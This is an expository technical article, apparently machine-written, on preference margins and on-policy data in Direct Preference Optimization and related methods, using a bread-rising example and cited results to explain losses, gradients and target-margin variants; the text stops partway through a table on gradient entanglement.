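# Preference margin and on-policy consistency in preference optimisation

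## What preference margin and on-policy consistency mean

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, a chosen one that a person or another model judged better and a rejected one. Training raises the model's probability of producing the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Developers usually do this once a model can already write fluently and follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, accurate or safe.

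People who make preference pairs want a clear gap in quality between the two responses, which is called the preference margin. They also want responses like those the model in training would write, which is called on-policy consistency. "Policy", a term from reinforcement learning, here means the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. "Margin" has at least four meanings in the literature, and researchers disagree about what counts as on-policy.

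### From comparisons to a loss

A comparison records which response won, not by how much. To turn comparisons into numbers, most methods rely on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

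$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The absolute level of the rewards has no meaning, because adding a constant to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

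Real data may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model does fit when the chosen responses come from one source and the rejected responses from another, drawn independently of each other for each prompt. Training then recovers a reward equal to the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under the chosen source and its probability under the rejected source. If a strong model's answers are paired with a weak model's in this way, the reward measures which model a text resembles, and it measures quality only to the extent that quality is what distinguishes the two. When the data do not fit, for instance because preferences are circular, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones.

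The older way to use such rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the policy to write responses with high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, the frozen copy of the model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

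Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the KL divergence, which measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far one probability distribution is from another. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The best policy for the objective above has a known form: it is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

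$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model and maximising the likelihood of the observed comparisons yields the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

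$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ holds triples of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (for "win") and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "lose"). The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over those triples, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with trainable parameters $\theta$. The quantity $s_\theta(y)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of $y$, in nats, and is negative if training has lowered it.

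In RLHF, the policy learns from responses it generates throughout training. Ordinary DPO never samples from the policy during training. It learns from a dataset of response pairs, which the developer can take from any source.

### Four quantities called "margin"

An invented example shows how the meanings differ. The prompt asks why bread rises. The chosen response, 60 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), explains that yeast gives off gas. The rejected response, 40 tokens long, attributes the rise entirely to the heat of the oven. A reward model on the Bradley-Terry scale scores the chosen response 4.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The policy gives them log-probabilities of −60 and −40 nats before training, and −58 and −48 partway through. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and let the loss include a target margin of 1.5.

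| Quantity | Formula | Before training | Part-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Implicit margin | $\beta\,[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)]$ | 0 | 1.0 |
| Target margin | $\gamma$, an offset in the loss | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Log-probability gap | $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ | −20 | −10 |

The reward margin is a property of the data, so training does not alter it. It is large here, since 95% of raters would prefer the yeast response. Its size depends on the scorer. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model called ArmoRM, and in its experiments the average scores are near 0.15 and the reward margins near 0.015. Put through the sigmoid, a margin of 0.015 would mean a 50.4% preference, which is almost chance and surely the wrong reading. Raw reward margins from different scorers are therefore not comparable.

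The implicit margin is the number inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss. It starts at zero for every pair because the policy and the reference policy are then identical. Part-way through training in the example, the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2 nats and the rejected response's has fallen by 8, so the implicit margin is a tenth of the 10-nat difference, or 1.0. If the reward model were right and DPO fitted it perfectly, the implicit margin would finish at 3.0, equal to the reward margin.

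Despite that link, a policy can come to separate two responses widely without one being much better than the other. This is a problem for methods that treat the implicit margin as a sign of data quality, such as β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ batch by batch on this basis. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues against the practice with examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data, including a pair with a very high implicit margin whose label looked close to reversed. These examples show that the proxy can fail, but there are too few of them to estimate how often it does.

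The target margin $\gamma$ is set by the designer and subtracted from the implicit margin $m_\theta$ in the loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma(m_\theta - \gamma)$. In the example, the part-way loss is 0.31 without the target and 0.97 with it, because the implicit margin is still 0.5 below the target. The target can differ from pair to pair. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) set it according to how strongly annotators preferred the winner, with equal steps between the grades of strength. They stress that it acts as a soft penalty, not a hard constraint. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, and takes the weaker preference's margin as a floor for the stronger one's.

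A target can also be an exact value to reach rather than a minimum to exceed. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) describes Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO with a squared-error loss, as setting the same target of 1/2 for every pair. The bread pair's implicit margin is already above that target, so further training with IPO would lower the margin.

The log-probability gap does not include the reference policy. Part-way through training the gap is −10, so the policy still makes the wrong answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the right one, even though the implicit margin is positive. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the implicit margin is $\beta$ times the policy's gap minus $\beta$ times the reference policy's gap, which here is −1.0 + 2.0 = 1.0. The gap also depends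 on length. Before training, both responses in the example have a log-probability of exactly −1 nat per token, and the whole gap of −20 comes from the chosen response being 20 tokens longer.

Perfect training would not always turn the gap positive either. With a reward margin of 3.0 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the bread pair would end at −20 + 30 = +10. With a reward margin of 1.0, it would end at −10, and the rejected response would still be more probable. Chen and colleagues tested four open models on one validation set, and the models gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 40 to 42% of pairs. Perfect optimisation would have reached 93 to 99% at the median setting of $\beta$. Dividing the log-probabilities by response length raised the models' figures only to 53 or 54%.

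Papers also use inconsistent names for these quantities. Chen and colleagues use "reward margin" for the implicit margin, Wang and colleagues use it for the gap in reward-model scores, and Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, use "preference margin" for the log-probability gap. For the bread pair part-way through training, these values are 1.0, 3.0 and −10, respectively. Rho uses "implicit reward margin" but leaves out $\beta$, which gives 10. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that a method "increases the margin" unless they know which quantity changed.

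### On-policy consistency as a matter of degree

In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) follow the usual definition, calling data on-policy when the model being trained generates the responses and off-policy when other models do. In practice, the difference is one of degree.

The most on-policy response is one that the current policy samples for that very prompt at the moment training uses it. Sampling this way slows training, which has to keep pausing while the model generates responses. The standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues samples both responses from the reference policy before training begins, so the pairs are exactly on-policy for the first update and come from an earlier checkpoint for every update after it. In the example above, the rejected response about the oven went from 1.0 to 1.2 nats per token, so it became less typical of the policy even though its text stayed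 the same.

Some developers refresh their samples for this reason. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) applies the same kinds of loss to models that generate speech tokens. It compares a route that keeps the initial model's rejected samples throughout with one that regenerates them halfway. The second route also begins with different chosen responses, so the comparison does not isolate the value of fresh samples.

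Responses are less on-policy when the same model writes them with extra text in its prompt. In Zhao and Li's Reflective Preference Optimization, an external model supplies a short hint about what went wrong in a first answer, and the policy then writes the chosen response with that hint in its prompt. Responses that another model has edited are less on-policy still, because the corrections are not the policy's own, though most of the wording may be. Responses that another model or a person wrote from scratch are the least on-policy. Zhou and colleagues used 63,000 pairs of this kind, with responses from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that many of these experiments use.

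A policy is a distribution over responses given a prompt, so changing the prompt changes the distribution even if the parameters stay the same. Zhao and Li call their hinted responses strictly on-policy because the same parameters produced every token, but the preference term in their loss scores the chosen response against the prompt without the hint. Suppose the model mentions yeast in 5% of its answers to the bare question and in 95% once a hint tells it to. On that feature alone, the KL divergence between the hinted and unhinted distributions is 2.65 nats. Their method also includes a separate term that shrinks the KL divergence between hinted and unhinted outputs, which would already be zero if the two distributions were the same.

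Wang and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to rewrite in its own tone answers from a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. On a scale where Gemma's ordinary samples averaged 0.91 and Qwen's original answers 0.54, the rewritten answers averaged 0.68. Although Gemma had generated every token, the rewrites scored closer to Qwen's answers than to Gemma's ordinary samples.

The slope also sorts responses by their source, which only roughly indicates how typical they are of the policy. For example, if a person answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, the policy would probably have written the same thing.

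### Three ways to measure it

The simplest measure is the log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to each token. Since every extra token lowers the sum, people usually divide by length and report nats per token. The result is still hard to interpret because models are much less certain on some prompts than on others. Vu and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the policy's own sample for the same prompt and convert the difference into a support score with a maximum of 1. They warn that a score of 1 does not prove that a text is on-policy. Any text that is at least as probable under the policy as its own sample scores 1, and this can include very bland text.

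KL divergence compares whole distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log p(y\mid x) - \log q(y\mid x)\big]$$

With $p$ as the source of the responses and $q$ as the policy, the KL divergence is the average number of nats by which the source's log-probability for its own text exceeds the policy's. This is the cleanest definition of distance from the policy, but it describes a source rather than a single response, and it requires the source's probabilities, which nobody has for a human writer. KL divergence also appears in the RLHF objective, where it measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. Zhao and Li compute a KL divergence between chosen and rejected responses as a sign of contrast, and they treat a high value as good.

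The consistency weight comes from Zhou and colleagues, who devised it for Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), a version of DPO that counts a pair for more when the policy would be likely to produce it:

$$w(x,y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_{v} p_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability the policy gives to token $v$ at that position, given the prompt and the response so far. The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The numerator is the probability of the token that appears in the response, and the denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. Multiplying the ratios and taking the $n$-th root gives a typical ratio per token.

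Suppose the policy gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The denominator is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so the tokens score 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. If every position has these probabilities, a response sampled from the policy, with each token appearing in proportion to its probability, has a weight of about 0.89. A response that always takes the most likely token has a weight of 1.30. The denominator is meant to keep uncertainty from being treated as inconsistency with the policy. Zhou and colleagues found that without it, the policy's own samples got widely varying weights because the model is more confident on some prompts than on others.

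Wang and colleagues, who use the same formula, report that on-policy text usually scores above 0.9 and off-policy text below 0.6. On their own samples, Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.91 and Meta's Llama-3-8B averaged 1.01. Scores can exceed 1, particularly when the sampling settings favour likelier tokens. Qwen's answers, which were off-policy for both models, averaged 0.54 under Gemma and 0.60 under Llama. The cut-offs are rules of thumb, because these averages come from only two policies, one outside model and one set of prompts.

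A weight of this kind measures how on-policy the data is, but does not turn off-policy data into on-policy data. An exact correction would also need the probability that the original source gave the text, which the formula leaves out. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise finds that WPO's weighting is not a correct off-policy correction, though it still improved on plain DPO in that paper's experiments.

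### Whether the two aims conflict

Under these definitions, a pair can meet both aims. Before training, both responses in the bread pair are at 1.0 nat per token. If the logarithm of the denominator averages −0.9 along each response, both have a consistency weight of about 0.90, and the reward margin is 3.0. A policy that is sometimes right about yeast and sometimes wrong could well write such a pair.

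Zhao and Li argue that two samples from one policy tend to share their style and mistakes, and so give training little to work with. Their formal argument is about the log-probability gap, which by symmetry averages zero for any two unlabelled samples from one distribution, however much the samples differ in quality. The concern about quality is still reasonable, and data from Wang and colleagues give it slight support. When they lowered the policy's sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.5, which makes it favour more likely tokens, the consistency weight of the responses rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and the reward margin of the pairs shrank from 0.0162 to 0.0148.

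Responses that differ more in quality often come from a source other than the policy, such as a stronger model, a person, or an editor who has fixed the mistakes. Does a developer who wants a wider quality gap have to accept text the policy would not have written?

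## How the margin enters the training gradient

The value of a wider quality gap depends on how it affects training. Each training step moves the policy's parameters slightly against the gradient of the loss. The DPO gradient is short enough to examine term by term, and the reward margin is not one of the terms.

### The gradient for one pair

For a single pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$, where $m_\theta = \beta\,[s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)]$ is the implicit margin. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference policy's log-probabilities are constants, so the gradient of $m_\theta$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the policy's own two log-probabilities. By the chain rule, the training step points in the direction

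$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \beta\;\sigma(-m_\theta)\;\big[g_w - g_l\big], \qquad g_w = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\quad g_l = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

The bracket sets the direction of the update, towards a higher probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The factors in front of it set the size. The sigmoid factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is the probability that the rejected response wins under the Bradley-Terry model with the policy's implicit rewards. It is therefore a prediction error, large when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order and small when it already separates the two correctly.

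Before training, the implicit margin is zero for every pair, so every pair starts with a factor of 1/2. The bread pair, with its reward margin of 3.0, gets the same weight as a pair of answers that nobody could tell apart. After that, the factor depends on how far training has already moved the pair. With $\beta$ at 0.1:

| $s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)$, in nats | Implicit margin | Sigmoid factor |
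|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 (every pair at the start) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 (the bread pair part-way) | 1 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 |

A pair at 50 nats has about one seventy-fifth of the weight of a fresh pair. A large implicit margin therefore gives a weak signal, so the common remark that a large margin gives a strong signal is wrong for this kind of margin. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "learning signal" for the sigmoid factor alone. That factor only partly determines the size of an update, and it does not indicate whether the label is right.

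### Where the reward margin does enter

The reward margin affects training through the labels. Suppose the dataset contains many comparisons of the same kind, and the better response wins each one with probability $p$. A correct label pushes the implicit margin up with weight $\sigma(-m)$, and a wrong label pushes it down with weight $\sigma(m)$. The average push is

$$p\,\sigma(-m) - (1-p)\,\sigma(m) = p - \sigma(m)$$

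The gradient weight is $p - 1/2$ at the start of training and falls to zero when $\sigma(m) = p$, which under Bradley-Terry happens when the implicit margin equals the reward margin.

| Reward margin | Correct labels | Average push at the start | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.05 | about 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | about 15 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.45 | about 1 |

The last column gives the number of independent labels needed for the average push to be two standard errors above zero. Below a reward margin of about 1, most of the updates cancel out, so a developer needs many comparisons to learn anything. Raising the margin from 0.2 to 1 multiplies the average push by 4.6, but raising it from 1 to 3 only doubles the push, and raising it further adds at most another 10%.

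Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) directly tested how unreliable labels affect preference training in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy, then repeated the training with 10% and 20% of the labels flipped at random. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 judges whether a model's answer beats a baseline answer. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers, was 21.3% before preference training. It rose to 29.3% after training on the clean labels, 26.2% with 10% of the labels flipped, and 24.5% with 20% flipped.

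By the formula above, random flips at a rate $\varepsilon$ shrink the average initial push by a factor of $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so flip rates of 10% and 20% reduce it to 80% and 60% of its clean value. The gain over the untrained model shrank further, to about 61% and 40%. The agreement is only rough, as expected, because the formula covers only the first step and the benchmark's standard error is about 1.4 points.

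The argument assumes that labels are sampled according to the Bradley-Terry model, but in many datasets they are not. Often a reward model scores both responses, and the one with the higher score is always labelled as preferred. Each pair's label is then fixed, so nothing opposes the push of $\sigma(-m)$ and the implicit margin has no natural stopping point. DPO treats a score gap of 0.2 exactly as it treats a gap of 3, although a small gap still suggests that people might well disagree with the reward model. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with advice on work stress. Choosing between hiking at weekends (reward 0.9) and stretching at one's desk (0.8) is close to a matter of taste, whereas choosing between hiking and getting drunk (0.1) is not.

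### The link to the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning moves the policy along the gradient of its expected reward. For on-policy pairs, DPO's first step goes in nearly the same direction, and the derivation shows what a clear preference margin and on-policy text each contribute.

Write $J(\theta)$ for the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$ and $g(y)$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. A standard identity gives $\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\,g(y)]$. Now draw two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ independently from the starting policy, and let a rater choose between them at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The sigmoid factor is 1/2. If $y_1$ wins, the step is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(g_1 - g_2)$, and if $y_2$ wins it is the opposite. Averaged over the rater's choice, the step is

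$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[2\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - 1\big]\,(g_1 - g_2) \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{4}\,(r_1 - r_2)(g_1 - g_2)$$

because $2\sigma(d) - 1$ is close to $d/2$ when $d$ is small. It remains to average over the two draws. Multiplying out gives four terms. The terms $r_1 g_1$ and $r_2 g_2$ each average to $\nabla J$. The cross terms average to zero, because the draws are independent and $g$ itself averages to zero under the policy (the probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero). The result is

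$$\mathbb{E}[\text{first DPO step}] \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla J(\theta)$$

per unit of learning rate, under plain gradient descent.

The assumption of small gaps matters least. For a gap of 1, the exact value of $2\sigma(d) - 1$ is 0.46 and the approximation gives 0.5; for a gap of 3, the values are 0.91 and 1.5. Without the approximation, the average first step is exactly $2\beta$ times the gradient of the policy's win rate against its own starting version. Once a response is nearly certain to beat its rivals, a larger gap therefore earns it almost no extra credit.

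The assumption that the policy wrote both responses matters more. If another source wrote the two responses independently, the same algebra gives $\tfrac{\beta}{2}$ times the covariance between $r$ and $g$ under that source. Each response is then weighted by how often the source, rather than the policy, would write it. Suppose the policy mistakenly blames the oven in half of its answers about bread, and the source never does. No training pair contains that mistake, so the gradient affects the probability of that mistake only indirectly, through parameters shared across texts.

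On-policy sampling can produce few pairs that differ on a given point. If the policy credits yeast in only 5% of its answers, the same formula shows that two random draws differ on that point 9.5% of the time. The remaining pairs provide no training signal about yeast. Sampling more responses and keeping the best and the worst helps, because eight draws have a 34% chance of including at least one answer of each kind. Such pairs no longer satisfy the independence assumption, but training on them still follows a policy gradient, for a reward that depends on rank. With $N$ draws and no ties, a response that outscores a fraction $F$ of the policy's output has an effective reward of $N[F^{N-1} - (1-F)^{N-1}]$, so the average step reinforces the policy's best responses, discourages its worst and has little effect on those in the middle.

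This describes only the first step. Once the policy has changed, the sigmoid factors differ from pair to pair and the stored responses are no longer exactly on-policy.

### Keeping the sigmoid factor from fading

With a fixed $\beta$, the sigmoid factor declines over training. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Qu and colleagues found that it starts high, falls and then levels off, and that its path varies greatly with $\beta$. Their method, Learning-Signal-Controlled DPO (LSC-DPO), adjusts $\beta$ during training to hold the factor near a chosen level.

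At each step $k$ the algorithm takes the batch average of $s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)$, which they write $m_k$ and which leaves out $\beta$. It compares $\beta_k m_k$, the average implicit margin, with a target level $z^*$ and then updates

$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k\,\exp\!\big[-\eta\,(\beta_k m_k - z^*)\big]$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast $\beta$ reacts. If the implicit margin is above the level, $\beta$ shrinks, and if it is below, $\beta$ grows. The rule settles where $\beta = z^*/m_k$. A level of 0.4 corresponds to a sigmoid factor of 0.40. The control switches on only after the factor has first fallen below a threshold, and it is stable as long as $\eta z^*$ is below 2. When Qu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 8 with $z^*$ at 0.4, which breaks that condition, the factor no longer followed its target reliably.

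The algorithm rescales $\beta$ to bring the batch average to $z^*$, and the loss contains no offset, so $z^*$ is not a target margin in the sense of the previous section.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, trained on UltraFeedback after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Compared with DPO, LSC-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen. Schedules that moved $\beta$ between the same initial and final values by a fixed formula reached only 19.1 to 20.3% on Llama, so the feedback seems to matter, not just the change in $\beta$.

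The reason LSC-DPO helps is less clear than its name suggests, because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. With an average difference of 100 nats and an initial $\beta$ of 0.01, plain DPO has a sigmoid factor of 0.27 and a total weight of 0.0027. LSC-DPO would lower $\beta$ to 0.004, which restores the factor to 0.40 but reduces the total weight to 0.0016. The measured gradients were also smaller, with an average norm of 73 under LSC-DPO and 90 under DPO after the control switched on. Larger updates therefore don't explain the method's advantage. The sigmoid factor also changed little. It was roughly 0.39 under DPO and 0.42 under LSC-DPO, working back from the average loss curvatures that Qu and colleagues report.

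A smaller $\beta$ also evens out the weights of different pairs, so that pairs the policy already separates keep contributing to the gradient, and it weakens the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The experiments do not separate these effects.

The starting value of $\beta$ matters at least as much as the controller. With an initial $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO scored 8.7% and LSC-DPO 19.1%, and at 0.8 they scored 6.6% and 15.2%. A large $\beta$ drives the factor down within the first steps, before the controller can respond. Qu and colleagues computed how much signal each run had lost early on and set a higher target for the rest of training to compensate. At an initial $\beta$ of 0.8, this raised LSC-DPO's score from 15.2% to 19.7%.

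In a side experiment in the same paper, Qu and colleagues re-scored published Llama-3-8B checkpoints on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of difficult prompts. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge because OpenAI has retired the GPT-4 version that earlier papers used. The model with supervised fine-tuning alone got 26.4%, the SimPO model 20.1% and the DPO model 16.3%. On AlpacaEval 2, by contrast, preference training looks like a large improvement over the same starting point. This matters for most of the win rates in this section, because it suggests that a gain of three or four points on one benchmark with one judge is decent evidence about that benchmark but weaker evidence about quality in general.

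### Target margins

A target margin $\gamma$ changes the sigmoid factor from $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ to $\sigma(\gamma - m_\theta)$ without changing the direction of the step. For the bread pair, a target of 1.5 raises the factor from 0.50 to 0.82 at the start and from 0.27 to 0.62 part-way through. A uniform target mostly prolongs training on pairs that the policy has already learned to separate, because the factor grows proportionally more for pairs with larger implicit margins. With this target, a pair with an implicit margin of −3 gets 1.04 times its former weight, a pair at zero gets 1.6 times, and a pair at +3 gets 3.8 times.

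The target margin $\gamma$ also moves the end point of training. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a target of 1.5 means that the policy must separate the two responses by a further 15 nats before the sigmoid factor falls to any given level. If the labels are sampled from a Bradley-Terry model, the opposing updates balance where $p\,\sigma(\gamma - m) = (1-p)\,\sigma(\gamma + m)$. For the bread pair, that point is an implicit margin of 4.45 instead of 3.0, or about 45 nats of relative change instead of 30. For a pair with a reward margin of 0.2, the implicit margin ends at 0.54, well over twice the value that the preferences justify. Raising $\gamma$ therefore trains the policy to move further from its reference on the same responses and labels.

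SimPO, which Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen published in 2024, uses a fixed target. It divides each response's log-probability by the response's length, multiplies the gap between the two results by $\beta$ and subtracts the same constant $\gamma$ for every pair. It therefore compares the target with a length-normalised log-probability gap rather than an implicit margin. For the bread pair, this gap is zero before training and 0.23 nats per token part-way through training. Because the loss has no reference policy, only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the model drifts.

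Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, point out that DPO itself can be read as a target-margin method. The target for the policy's log-probability gap is the reference policy's gap, with both multiplied by $\beta$. Part-way through training, the bread pair is well above that target, so the factor has already dropped to 0.27 even though the policy still finds the oven answer far more probable. Deng and colleagues call this underfitting. In the opposite case, which they call overfitting, the reference already ranks a pair correctly by a wide gap, but the pair still starts with a factor of 1/2, like any other, and gets training it does not need.

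The method keeps SimPO's length-normalised gap but gives each pair its own target margin. The target is zero for pairs whose gap is above the batch average, and it increases the further a pair's gap falls below that average. On AlpacaEval 2, the method beat SimPO in all four settings tested, by 1.4 to 4.4 points of length-controlled win rate. The largest gain, from 22.0% to 26.4%, was on Llama-3-8B without Meta's instruction tuning.

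Sun and colleagues adapt the target in the opposite way. Their method, γ-PO, sets larger targets for pairs with larger gaps. They call this gap the reward margin, but compute it from the policy's own log-probabilities. They reason that if the policy cannot separate a pair, its label is probably doubtful. γ-PO also beats SimPO on all four of their models, by 1.1 to 5.7 points, with the largest gain on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 33.3% to 39.0%.

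The two rules rest on conflicting interpretations of a small gap, which cannot both be right. A pair that the policy ranks wrongly may be a hard case with a good label, which should get more weight in training, or a mislabelled one, which should get less, and the policy's log-probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two. The main comparisons in *AMaPO* do not include γ-PO. The paper's ablations also give some reason to doubt that its rule repairs a basic flaw in the loss, because the effect of such a repair should not depend so much on the setting. On the Llama model without Meta's instruction tuning, removing the zero target for well-ranked pairs cut the win rate from 26.3% to 22.3%. On the instruction-tuned Llama, whose training pairs were its own samples, the same removal raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6%, although the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell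 from 7.2 to 6.7.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) set the target from the texts instead of the policy. Their offset is $\tau\,\Delta(y_w, y_l)$, where $\tau$ is a constant and $\Delta$ is a distance in meaning, such as one minus the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings. Responses that mean nearly the same thing get almost no target, and clearly different ones get a large target. They also argue that some margin is necessary in principle. If two responses are so alike that no model in a given class can score them far apart, a model that scores them equally has a logistic loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, which is nearly the lowest loss any model in the class can reach on that pair. That model still hasn't ranked the pair, so a nearly minimal loss does not guarantee a correct ranking.

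This is a fair point about losses, but adding a target helps less than the word "necessary" implies. On the same pair, a loss with a target has the same problem, since the tied model's loss is again very close to the best available. Mohri and Zhong's bound accounts for this with an extra term that measures how far the class falls short of the margin, and here that term is close to its worst value of 1. A target tightens the guarantee only for pairs the model can separate.

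Their experiments are encouraging, though one result is puzzling. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, among the most ambiguous fifth of the ambiguous held-out pairs, DPO ranked 59% correctly, SimPO 65% and their method 70%. In a separate run with Qwen2.5-7B, PairRM, a ranking model, placed their model's answers above DPO's 58.5% of the time. The puzzling result comes from a test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms, where DPO stalled at an implicit margin of about 1.7 and their method reached 6.3. The formula does not explain this difference. DPO has no target to relax, and their offset is never negative, so on such pairs it can at most bring their loss back to DPO's. A wider separation between synonyms is also the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

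Mohri and Zhong's options include making the target proportional to the reward margin, which would bring the size of the quality gap directly into the gradient. If the target equalled the reward margin, pairs with gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3 would start with factors of 0.55, 0.73 and 0.95 instead of 0.50 each.

### When the two responses resemble each other

The discussion so far covers only the size of the step. The step's effect on each response depends on the two gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$. Because of this dependence, DPO can go wrong even when the label is correct and the implicit margin is growing.

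Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the effect to first order. One step changes the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the sigmoid factor. The change in a log-probability is roughly its gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters:

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

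Subtracting one from the other gives $C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the implicit margin grows whatever happens. But the chosen response gains probability only if the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient gradient entanglement. Invented numbers show the possibilities, with changes in multiples of $C$:

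| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | Chosen | Rejected | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | 3 |

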